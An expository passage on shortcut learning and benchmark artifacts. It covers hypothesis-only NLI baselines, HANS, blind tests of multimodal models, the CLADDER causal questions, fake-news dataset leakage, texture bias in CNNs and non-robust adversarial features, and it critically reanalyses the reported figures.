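Some of the best-known results of this kind come from natural language inference, where a model classifies how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, are related. For example, the premise "A man is playing a guitar on a street corner" entails "A man is outdoors", which must be true if the premise is. It contradicts "The man is asleep" and is neutral towards "The man needs money", which could be true or false.

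To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two widely used datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels. People who do this for hours find shortcuts, such as adding "not" or "never" to write a contradiction, or making the premise vaguer to write a safe entailment.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses, without the premises. It labeled about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI correctly, where guessing would get about a third. Negation and vagueness were strongly correlated with particular labels. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues also tested hypothesis-only models in 2018, on ten inference datasets, and did better than always choosing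 the most common label on six of them.

An ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal these clues, which are like the date stamp on the cow pictures in that respect. Splitting the data by worker helps with personal quirks, but not with habits that most workers share, which probably include using "not".

### A shortcut that needs both sentences

A model can also take a shortcut that involves the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. This word-overlap rule is often right. It works for the guitarist and "A man is playing a guitar", for example. But consider this pair:

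- Premise: The nurse thanked the pilot.
- Hypothesis: The pilot thanked the nurse.

Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so the overlap rule gives "entailment". But the premise leaves open whether the pilot thanked anyone. To label the pair correctly, a model has to track who did what to whom, which the rule ignores.

McCoy and colleagues also looked at two narrower versions of the rule. A model following the first accepts any hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise, so it wrongly concludes from "The teacher behind the children laughed" that the children laughed. A model following the second accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, so it wrongly concludes from "If the river floods, the road closes" that the river floods. The researchers built a test set called HANS with many examples on which the rules fail. Models trained on MultiNLI, including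 BERT, which was then one of the best language models, did very poorly on it.

HANS is a diagnostic test and doesn't estimate how often a model errs on ordinary text, where sentence pairs like those in HANS may be rare. A low score also doesn't show that BERT couldn't learn the grammar. If word overlap and entailment nearly always went together in the training pairs, training on them may have done little to teach it the grammar.

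### What a partial-input baseline can prove

A hypothesis-only model cannot find the overlap rule, because overlap is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis. So a dataset may contain a shortcut even when a partial-input baseline fails. Suppose a formatting error adds a stray space to the end of half the premises and half the hypotheses, and the right answer is "entailment" exactly when both sentences have the space or neither does. If the two labels are equally common, checking one sentence for the space gives 50% accuracy, while checking both gives 100%.

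Feng and colleagues made this argument in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), using both synthetic and real data. In one group of real examples, the hypothesis is that a boy is crying. The hypothesis alone is weak evidence for the answer, since some premises do describe a crying boy. But when the premise contains the word "camera", the answer is "contradiction", mostly because children in such premises are smiling at the camera. A model could learn to predict "contradiction" from "camera" and "crying" together without understanding either sentence.

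Success without the premise is also easy to misread. As with the X-rays, a model doesn't necessarily use a cue just because it's available, and a model that receives both sentences may have found something more reliable. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) with asking whether models trained on full pairs ignore the premise, and with proposing to test this by altering the examples.

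*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports what happens when models trained on full MultiNLI pairs are tested without the premise. The accuracy of BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet, fell to between 35% and 36%, about what one gets by always giving the most common label. An older type of network still scored 45%. This is weak evidence that BERT relies less on the hypothesis alone. The models had no examples with a missing premise in training, and they may have responded by giving nearly every hypothesis the same label. That would produce 35% even if they relied heavily on "not" whenever a premise was present.

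Leaving the premise in place and editing out the cue is more informative. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains *never*", and writes each as a small program that can check any example. Statistical tests select the patterns associated with a label. In MultiNLI, for instance, the odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high when "never" appears. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the relation between the sentences. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

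The procedure confirmed nine of the ten patterns tested on BERT. On RoBERTa it confirmed six, and RoBERTa was not affected by the contradiction cues that BERT used, although both models were trained on the same data. In a separate test on classifiers of positive and negative reviews, the procedure confirmed none of the patterns. So whether a model uses an available shortcut can depend on the model, and running a baseline on the dataset can't show whether a particular model does. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the classifiers on data balanced for the confirmed cues, accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.58 percentage points.

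The evidence for any single pattern is weaker than it appears from the count. When an example contained several patterns, the rewriting model removed them together, so some of the effect attributed to one pattern may come from another.

### Pictures that were never sent

The same questions now arise for multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. In March 2026, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues) tested four leading models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Three of the six benchmarks were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for clinical cases). Each model answered every benchmark twice, once normally and once with the images or video frames left out. The prompt stayed the same and didn't mention that anything was missing.

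The models kept an average of 70–80% of their full accuracy without the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, and Asadi and colleagues put the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

These percentages look worse than they should because they count lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 50% of four-option questions right without images and 70% with them. It keeps 50/70, or 71%, of its score. But guessing alone would have given 25%. Measured from there, the model gains 45 points with images and 25 without, so it keeps 56% of its gain over chance. In general the corrected share is

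(blind accuracy − chance) / (full accuracy − chance).

Asadi and colleagues report the number of blind successes for three of the models on three of the benchmarks, so the correction can be applied to real results. MMMU-Pro has four options per question, and the other two benchmarks have five.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Share of score kept | Share of gain over chance kept |
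|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
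| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The finding still holds after the correction, but it is weaker. Most of the scores without images are about twice the guessing level, far too high for luck. But the images add between 17 and 40 points, so the models clearly used them for many questions. Gemini 3 Pro, which did best with images on all three benchmarks, did worst without them. Perhaps it relies more on the images, or it declined to answer more often without them, which would count as a wrong answer.

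Asadi and colleagues write that blind accuracy exceeded the extra accuracy from images for every model on every benchmark, but the figures for Gemini 3 Pro don't fit this claim. On MicroVQA, its blind accuracy is 32.1% and images add 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, its blind accuracy is 37.9% and images add 39.9 points.

The counts don't show a medical gap either. Averaged over the three models, the share of the score kept without the images is 63% on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and 64% on MMMU-Pro. The gap must come from Claude Opus 4.5, which is missing from the counts, or from VQA-RAD. VQA-RAD has 430 yes-or-no questions, so random guessing gets about half of them right. If a model scores 70% with the images, random guessing would match 71% of that score. Medical questions may still be easier to guess, since some diagnoses are much more common than others, as Asadi and colleagues suggest,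 but the uncorrected percentages are poor evidence for this.

### Where the blind answers come from

Some of the blind success has ordinary causes rather than an interesting artifact. A clinical question often begins with a paragraph about the patient's age, symptoms and test results, and a good doctor might reach the diagnosis from that paragraph alone. The fault there is in the problem statement, which makes the picture unnecessary. Other questions have implausible wrong options, and some may have been in the models' training data, since these benchmarks are public. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt merely named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about these benchmarks in particular.

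There is direct evidence that the text of one benchmark, ReXVQA, reveals the answers. ReXVQA contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 of the questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison was unfair, since the small model had trained on the benchmark's own questions and the radiologists presumably hadn't studied them. But the result is decisive as a partial-input baseline, because the model could only have used the text.

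A model's explanations don't reveal whether it used the picture. In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images that were never attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When asked about the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro estimated ninety-eight people. Such a description reads just like one based on a real photograph. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which looks for signs of this behaviour inside the models, therefore treats it as impossible to observe from a single answer and compares each model's responses with and without the image.

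The result of a blind test also depends on its wording. Benchmark builders often look for questions that can be answered without the picture by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. In 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when the image was left out without any mention. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two modes. They may be right, but their guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. Either way, a benchmark that passes the guessing test may still be easy to answer without the images.

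How much the image improves accuracy also varies by subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured this gain in ten domains and found that it ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points. An average across the ten would accurately describe very few of them.

### Deleting the part that requires reasoning

Researchers can run the same check on text-only questions. CLADDER is a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables influence which (the causal graph), gives some probabilities, and asks, for instance, whether an action would make an outcome more likely. Because the program can produce new questions at will, models can't have memorised them.

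In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) deleted the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions. Without these, the questions have no definite answer in the formal theory, but five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points of accuracy. When the researchers deleted probabilities instead, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

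The generator follows patterns, so one can answer many questions just by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a standard method that combines many simple decision trees, reached 87% using surface features of the text. Clarke and colleagues think the language models probably learned such patterns from the many copies of CLADDER data online.

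Correct answers without the graph are weaker evidence against causal reasoning than they seem. A person given only the probabilities might well assume the simplest possible graph, compare the two numbers and be right, and the same person could still use the graph properly when it was there. The effect of deleting single words is harder to explain this way. Removing "hard" from "hard-working", a change that should not affect any sound method of causal reasoning, made GPT-5.2 wrong nearly every time on one question it had always answered correctly.

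On CounterBench, a second benchmark that asks similar questions, the leading language models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. But the random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1%. CounterBench evidently also contains usable surface patterns, which the language models weren't using. If those models did well on CLADDER through shortcuts, their shortcuts were different from the forest's.

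### Fake news by publisher and by length

A model may need very little of an article to classify it as fake news. The ISOT collection pairs 21,417 genuine articles, all from the news agency Reuters, with 23,481 from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Published accuracies are often above 98%. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a classifier on only the subject label attached to each article. It made no mistakes, because genuine articles are labelled "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and fake ones carry six other labels.

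Removing the obvious giveaways from the fake-news data barely lowers the classifier's score. Verma dropped the subject label, cut the name "Reuters" (present in 99.2% of genuine articles and 0.04% of fake ones) and deleted duplicates, which had put copies of 19% of the test articles into the training set. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles flagged, fell from 0.994 to 0.981, where 1 is perfect. It was still 0.926 after the thousand most informative words were also removed. The classifier relied on house style, recognizing Reuters by weekday names and attributions with "said", and the fake-news websites by "video" and "featured image".

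Verma then trained classifiers on articles with some subject labels and tested them on articles with others. A simple linear classifier's F1 score fell from 0.991 to 0.807, but much of the drop was because fake articles made up only 12% of the new test set, down from 46%. With the original proportion restored, it scored 0.943. DistilBERT, a small language model, had done slightly better than the linear classifier on the ordinary test. On the new subjects it scored 0.259, or 0.689 with the proportion restored, and it flagged about 77% of the genuine articles as fake. Its score of 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training subjects didn't reveal this problem. Splitting the articles by date didn't reveal it either, since a publisher's style changes little in a year or two.

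Finally, Verma tested the models on LIAR, an independent set of 1,267 political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than a rule that labels every statement true. LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for ISOT's articles. The models therefore faced a new format as well as new sources, so house style alone can't explain the size of the drop. But they could do well on ISOT by learning only house style. Separating truth from style would require a collection with true and false articles from the same publisher, which ISOT lacks.

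Length may act as a similar cue. In Ax-to-Grind, a collection of Urdu news, fake articles average 117 words and genuine ones 35. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a multilingual language model on this collection, and it scored 0.929 on held-out articles. On a second Urdu collection, in which both kinds of article average 160 to 170 words, the model classified 99.7% of articles as fake, and its accuracy was 50.1%. The paper's headline score of 0.005 is the F1 for genuine articles only, which makes the result look worse than chance. A model trained on the second collection and tested on the first classified 77% of articles correctly.

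We would expect this if the model had learned that long articles are fake, but Haroon didn't test length directly. No classifier in the study used length alone, so we don't know how well length predicts the label. When Haroon cut every article in the first collection to 50 words, the score fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. That seems to count against the length explanation, although a 50-word limit still leaves many genuine articles shorter than the fake ones. The collections also differ in sources and topics. A better test would shorten the articles in the second collection to 35 words and check whether the model starts calling them genuine.

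### Contrast sets

If the examples permit a shortcut, the remedy is to change them. To build a contrast set, people edit test examples by hand, altering each one slightly so that the right answer changes but nearly everything else stays the same. For example, the premise "Two dogs are sleeping on the porch" entails the hypothesis "The dogs are not awake", but replacing "sleeping" with "barking" changes the answer to "contradiction".

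Researchers can pair each hypothesis with two premises that require different answers. A hypothesis-only model must give the same answer both times, so it can be right only once. If a model earns a point only for getting both right, the hypothesis-only model scores zero, however many clues the hypotheses contain. Researchers can do the same with pictures by asking one question about two similar images that have different answers.

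These edits complement the ones in *UNMASK*, which remove a cue but keep the meaning to test whether a model depends on that cue. A contrast set changes the meaning while keeping most of the cues, to test whether the model responds to what matters. Contrast sets are laborious to make because people have to write and check each edit. They also tend to make the kinds of change that occur to them, and their own habits can introduce new patterns into the data.

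### Adversarial filtering

Filtering takes less work. Researchers run one or more models on the examples, often with part of the input missing, and remove those the models answer correctly. They hope the remaining examples require the intended ability.

The procedure can create a new artifact while removing an old one. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "not", and 70 of them are contradictions. A hypothesis-only model labels all 100 as contradictions, so the filter deletes the 70 that the model gets right. None of the remaining 30 are contradictions, so a model trained on the filtered data can learn that "not" rules out contradiction. Deleting only 55 of the 70 would be better, because it would leave 15 contradictions among 45 hypotheses, the one in three expected if "not" were unrelated to the label.

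A filter also removes only the clues that the models it relies on can use. MMMU-Pro was built by filtering out questions that text-only models could answer, but the models in the Stanford study still answered 45–50% of its questions correctly without images.

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, for comparing a chosen group of models. It deletes every question that any model in the group answers correctly without the image. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, only 23–26% of the questions remained on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. Lucky guesses could account for much of that loss. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time, so the filter would delete nearly half the questions even if all of them required the image.

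The scores on the surviving questions are hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, the models' accuracy with images fell from 62–69% to 15–23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. This doesn't show that the images were useless, because the filter kept only the questions that all three models had answered wrongly without them. A model that repeated its blind answers would score 0% on these questions, so 20% isn't the right point of comparison. On the other two benchmarks, the order of the models changed, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that blind answers had distorted the original rankings. But only the second- and third-place models swapped places, by about five questions out of 428 and ten out of 514, which could easily be chance. Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores aren't absolute measures and don't apply to models outside the group.

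Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, the answer key is wrong for 40. The filter deletes three quarters of the other 960, leaving 240. It deletes few of the faulty ones, because a model seldom guesses the wrong answer in the key, so perhaps 30 remain. Their share rises from 4% to 11%, and a model that reads the picture correctly is marked wrong on those questions.

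## Object recognition by texture and by patterns people cannot see

Testing a model without the X-ray is fair because everyone agrees that answering a question about an X-ray should require seeing it. In object recognition, the suspect cue is often part of the object. An elephant's skin is as much a part of the elephant as its outline, so a network that recognises elephants by their skin is not relying on a data artifact in the way that a network reading a hospital's metal marker is. The network that relies on skin may still fail on pictures that people find easy.

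Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs. The version most researchers use has over a million training images in 1,000 categories.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Convolutional networks were usually thought to detect edges in their early layers, combine the edges into parts such as wheels in later layers, and recognise the whole shape in the last layers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks instead rely mainly on texture, the repeating pattern of a surface. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The four networks in the study had classified all the source pictures correctly, so any network that failed to label this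 image a cat had recognised the cat in the original picture.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 categories, under instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the cat in elephant skin, ResNet-50's top three answers were Indian elephant, indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan.

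An image that combines one object's shape with another's texture has no right answer, so "texture bias" here means a difference from people, not an error. The preference for texture varies with the object. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes a similar test with 40 silhouettes, each covered with another object's surface. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for only five. But it relied more on shape than on texture for man-made and rigid objects, and more on texture for animals.

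### Training on repainted photographs

To test whether the preference for texture came from the architecture or the photographs, Geirhos and colleagues gave each photograph in ImageNet the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved the outlines of objects, but their textures no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape in 81% of the conflict cases, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs. Most of the original preference must therefore have come from the training images.

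The table shows how often the right category was among a network's top five answers. BagNet-9 is a modified ResNet-50 that classifies images using patches of 9 by 9 pixels and can't use the arrangement of the patches.

| Training images | Test images | ResNet-50 | BagNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 92.9% | 70.0% |
| Ordinary | Repainted | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Repainted | Repainted | 79.0% | 10.0% |
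| Repainted | Ordinary | 82.6% | 10.9% |

BagNet-9 scores 70% on ordinary photographs, which shows how well a network can do on this benchmark using tiny surface details. When textures already reduce the error, empirical risk minimisation does little to make a network learn outlines.

Texture is still evidence about what an object is, and ignoring it lowers accuracy. The network trained on repainted images got 60.2% of ordinary photographs right, counting only first answers, compared with 76.1% for the network trained on ordinary photographs. The best network, trained on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary photographs, scored 76.7%. Using it as the basis for a system that locates objects in pictures raised that system's score from 70.7 to 75.1.

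The network trained on repainted images was also more accurate under most distortions, such as added noise, although it had not been trained on them. Blur was the exception, perhaps because paintings contain many sharp edges and the network had learned to rely on them. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gains to shape, but repainting also exposes a network to a far greater variety of surfaces, which might help even if the network learned nothing more about shape.

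### What the shape share leaves out

The share of shape answers excludes answers that match neither cue. A network that named the shape in 10 images out of 100, the texture in 2 and something else in the other 88 would recognise very little, but its shape share would be 83%, slightly higher than that of the retrained ResNet-50.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five leading networks on objects that had only an outer contour and another object's texture. The networks identified the shape correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, so shape made up 56% of their correct answers. People identified the shape correctly in 87% of trials when asked for the shape, and the texture in 56% when asked for the texture. The same calculation gives people a shape share of 61%, close to the networks' figure, but theirs measures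 ability rather than preference because they had separate instructions for each cue. The gap in shape accuracy, 35% against 87%, is the more important result.

Tom Burgert and colleagues reject the original conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They object to setting two cues against each other when a network might normally use both. Instead, they suppressed shape, texture or colour in turn and measured how much accuracy fell. On this test, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small contours such as the edge of an ear. The two results may be compatible. Filling a cat with elephant skin also covers its eyes, whiskers and the fine edges of its fur, so a network that relied on them would fail to recognise the cat and appear biased towards texture.

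Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images on texture. This fits the repainting experiment, where the cue a network relied on also depended on its training images.

A network can use local contours without being sensitive to how they fit together. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, rearranged animal silhouettes in a way that kept the local features but disrupted the overall arrangement. This made the animals harder to recognise for people but not for the networks. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of pictures made from the same pieces in different arrangements, so that one might show a wolf and the other an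 elephant. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, so, as with a contrast set, it can't succeed by using the pieces alone. The test doesn't penalise a network for also using texture.

### Silhouettes filled with crosses

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much larger comparison in *iScience*. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of many designs. The news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* that some pictures were solid black silhouettes, some were patches of texture without an outline, and some were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal details but destroyed the overall shape.

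No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks did consistently worse than people. Networks trained on both images and text were considerably more like people in general, but not when the object's overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled outlines of objects with small crosses. People still named the objects easily, but most networks failed, classifying cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, chain mail or nematode worms. These mistakes are a little less strange given that the networks had to choose from ImageNet's categories, which include those three but not "an outline full of crosses". A grid of crosses also looks something like a crossword. The failure is still informative, because people could recognize the objects from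 the same outlines.

More training data can improve results, at least on a related task. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the outlines of objects into fragments. People remained accurate with few fragments, while most networks did little better than guessing. However, networks trained on billions of images began to approach human accuracy. The comparison covered 50 people and 1,038 networks, with objects from 12 categories, according to the same group's conference abstract, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026).

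In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Ali Kayyam (2026) of the chip company BrainChip argues that data won't solve texture bias in convolutional networks that pass information forward only once, without feedback, because the bias comes from their architecture. The jump in shape share from 22% to 81% in an unchanged ResNet-50 counts against this view, because it shows that data can greatly alter the preference. But a higher shape share could come from local contours, and Baker and Elder's results with silhouettes give some reason to think that these networks don't combine such contours into a whole as people do. Kayyam could therefore be right about whole shapes even if the architecture doesn't make the preference for texture unavoidable.

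### Patterns that are reliable and invisible

Besides texture, networks use patterns that people can't see. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them.

A pattern can be too faint to see and still identify an object reliably. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, split into two equal sets like the two colors of a checkerboard. In pictures of cats, pixels in the first set are on average 0.01 brighter than usual, and those in the second are 0.01 darker. In pictures of dogs it is the other way round. Each pixel's brightness varies by about 0.3 from picture to picture, so a single pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. But a network can add up the first set, subtract the second and divide by 10,000. If the pixels vary independently, the result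 varies by only 0.003 around 0.01 for cats or −0.01 for dogs, so its sign is right more than 99.9% of the time.

An attacker can reverse the pattern by changing each pixel by 0.02, about five steps on the usual 256-level scale. People would hardly notice the change, but the rule would then classify nearly every cat as a dog.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define such patterns precisely. Let y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let a feature f be any number computed from the picture x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if the average of

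y × f(x)

is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to every picture. For the checkerboard, the average is 0.96 before the attack and −0.96 after it, so the pattern is useful but not robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both reduce the error on unaltered pictures.

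### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether real photographs contain such patterns. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The experiment had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a class at random, for example "cat".
3. Change the pixels very slightly until the network classifies the photograph as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
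4. Label the altered photograph "cat". Repeat this for the whole training set, so that most of the labels look wrong to a person.
5. Train a new network on the altered photographs alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The second network scored 63.3%. It would have scored about 10% if the changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, because it would then have learned nothing about real cats.

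In a stricter version, the new label depended on the old one. For instance, every dog was labeled "cat" and every cat "frog". Visible features predicted the training labels perfectly but led to the wrong answer on ordinary photographs. A network that learned only these features would call every dog in the test set a cat and score zero. The real network scored 43.7%. This is a cue-conflict test in which the invisible cue indicated the right answer, and the network often followed it.

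Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes, gave higher scores:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels set by the old ones | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues also removed the fragile patterns. For each photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and changed it until a network trained to resist attacks produced nearly the same features for it as for the first. They gave the changed image the first photograph's label. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way did well on the original test set and resisted attacks fairly well. When they built the images using an ordinary network's features instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. The weakness therefore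 comes partly from the data and not only from the training method.

This also helps explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same faint patterns because the photographs contain them. When the researchers trained five architectures on the altered images, the architectures that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

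### Real features, bugs or artifacts

The relabelling experiment rules out overfitting, but not a data artifact. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a faint pattern from a camera sensor or image compression could have helped the network, like the date stamp on the cow pictures. Photographs from different cameras and websites would be a better test.

Later researchers disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of features that people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could alter such a detail without changing the animal as a whole. On this hypothesis, these patterns do represent parts of the animal, and they are unfamiliar to people only in how easily they can be disrupted.

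*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns are as useful as natural features, a network should also be able to learn good representations from them without training on labels. It reports that they did poorly with methods of this kind, such as predicting hidden parts of an image. The patterns may therefore be shortcuts that suit labelled training in particular. The 63.3% is still far above guessing, but the patterns are features in a weaker sense than an ear or a tail is.

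Some adversarial examples involve no useful pattern. Preetum Nakkiran made altered images that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing about ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that useful fragile patterns exist and are enough to make networks vulnerable. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs" because they exploit blind spots in one network's weights.

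Gabriel Goh raised a different problem. The small changes might also have added faint traces of ordinary, visible features of the new class. He found that these traces could account for a small part of the accuracy when the new labels were random. They are less of a worry in the stricter version of the experiment, where the visible features as a whole favour the wrong answer.

### Lens flare and other useful artifacts

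The philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses the same results in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). The networks may be detecting real regularities that people have missed, which would be worth investigating. The patterns may instead be artifacts of the way networks process images, but Buckner argues that they would still have some value.

His comparison is with lens flare, the bright streaks and spots in a photograph taken towards the sun. They come from light reflecting inside the lens, not from anything that looks like them in the scene or from a fault in the camera. A naive viewer might take them for objects in the sky, but someone who knows their cause can use them to work out where the sun was. Scientists similarly have to learn how their instruments produce artifacts, so they can discard some and interpret others.

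The colour that a camera flash gives to pupils in a photograph can carry medical information about the eye. The flash reflects off the back of the eye and makes the pupils look red, which most people regard as a flaw in the picture. But if one of a child's pupils looks white instead, the cause may be a tumour of the retina, and doctors advise having the eye checked.

People who know where a pattern comes from can also tell when to stop trusting it. For example, if they know that the reversed black and white in some of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from the archive, they can see that changing the archive's settings would remove the cue.

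The main practical weakness of Buckner's argument is that it depends on finding a pattern's origin. Lens flare has one cause, which optics explains, but a network may combine thousands of faint patterns, each with a different cause or none that anyone can describe. An artifact may also carry information about the wrong thing, such as lens flare that carries information about the sun when researchers want to identify a bird in the picture. The argument is a reason to study a strange pattern before discarding it, but not a reason to rely on the pattern in the meantime.

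### Four meanings of "spurious"

Researchers often call an unwanted cue "spurious". In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if it arises by coincidence or from a common cause, without either causing the other. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field's literature, Samuel Bell and Skyler Wang found that machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. They distinguish four meanings: a correlation may be spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it doesn't generalise to new data, because a person wouldn't use it, or because using it causes harm.

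Suppose a phone app sorts pictures by the animals in them and recognises elephants by the texture of their skin. It works well on photographs but misses most of the elephants when users scan their children's drawings.

- **Irrelevant:** no. The skin is part of the animal that the app is supposed to recognise.
- **Not generalising:** yes. The cue works on new photographs but fails on crayon drawings.
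- **Not human-like:** yes. People can use skin as a clue, but in the cue-conflict test they nearly always went by shape.
- **Harmful:** no. A drawing in the wrong album does no real damage.

Whether it is a problem that a network recognises elephants by skin texture depends on how the network is used. If nobody uses it on drawings, skin texture generalises well enough, and the only objection is that people use different cues. If a village uses the same network to warn of elephants at dusk, when skin is hard to see, relying on texture becomes harmful because a missed elephant could kill someone.

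People can't use the faint patterns in CIFAR-10 because they can't see them. The patterns generalise to the held-out photographs, but that doesn't show how well they would work on photographs from elsewhere. Whether they are harmful depends on whether anyone has a reason to attack the system. Whether they are relevant depends on where they come from, since a trace of fur, unlike a trace of image compression, is relevant to recognising a cat.

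## Benchmarks built a second time: which conclusions survive

Much of the case for benchmarks rests on experiments in which researchers built a new version of a well-known test set and scored existing models on it. For about a decade, research groups had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test pictures and kept whatever changes raised the score. The researchers worried that some of those changes might help only on those pictures.

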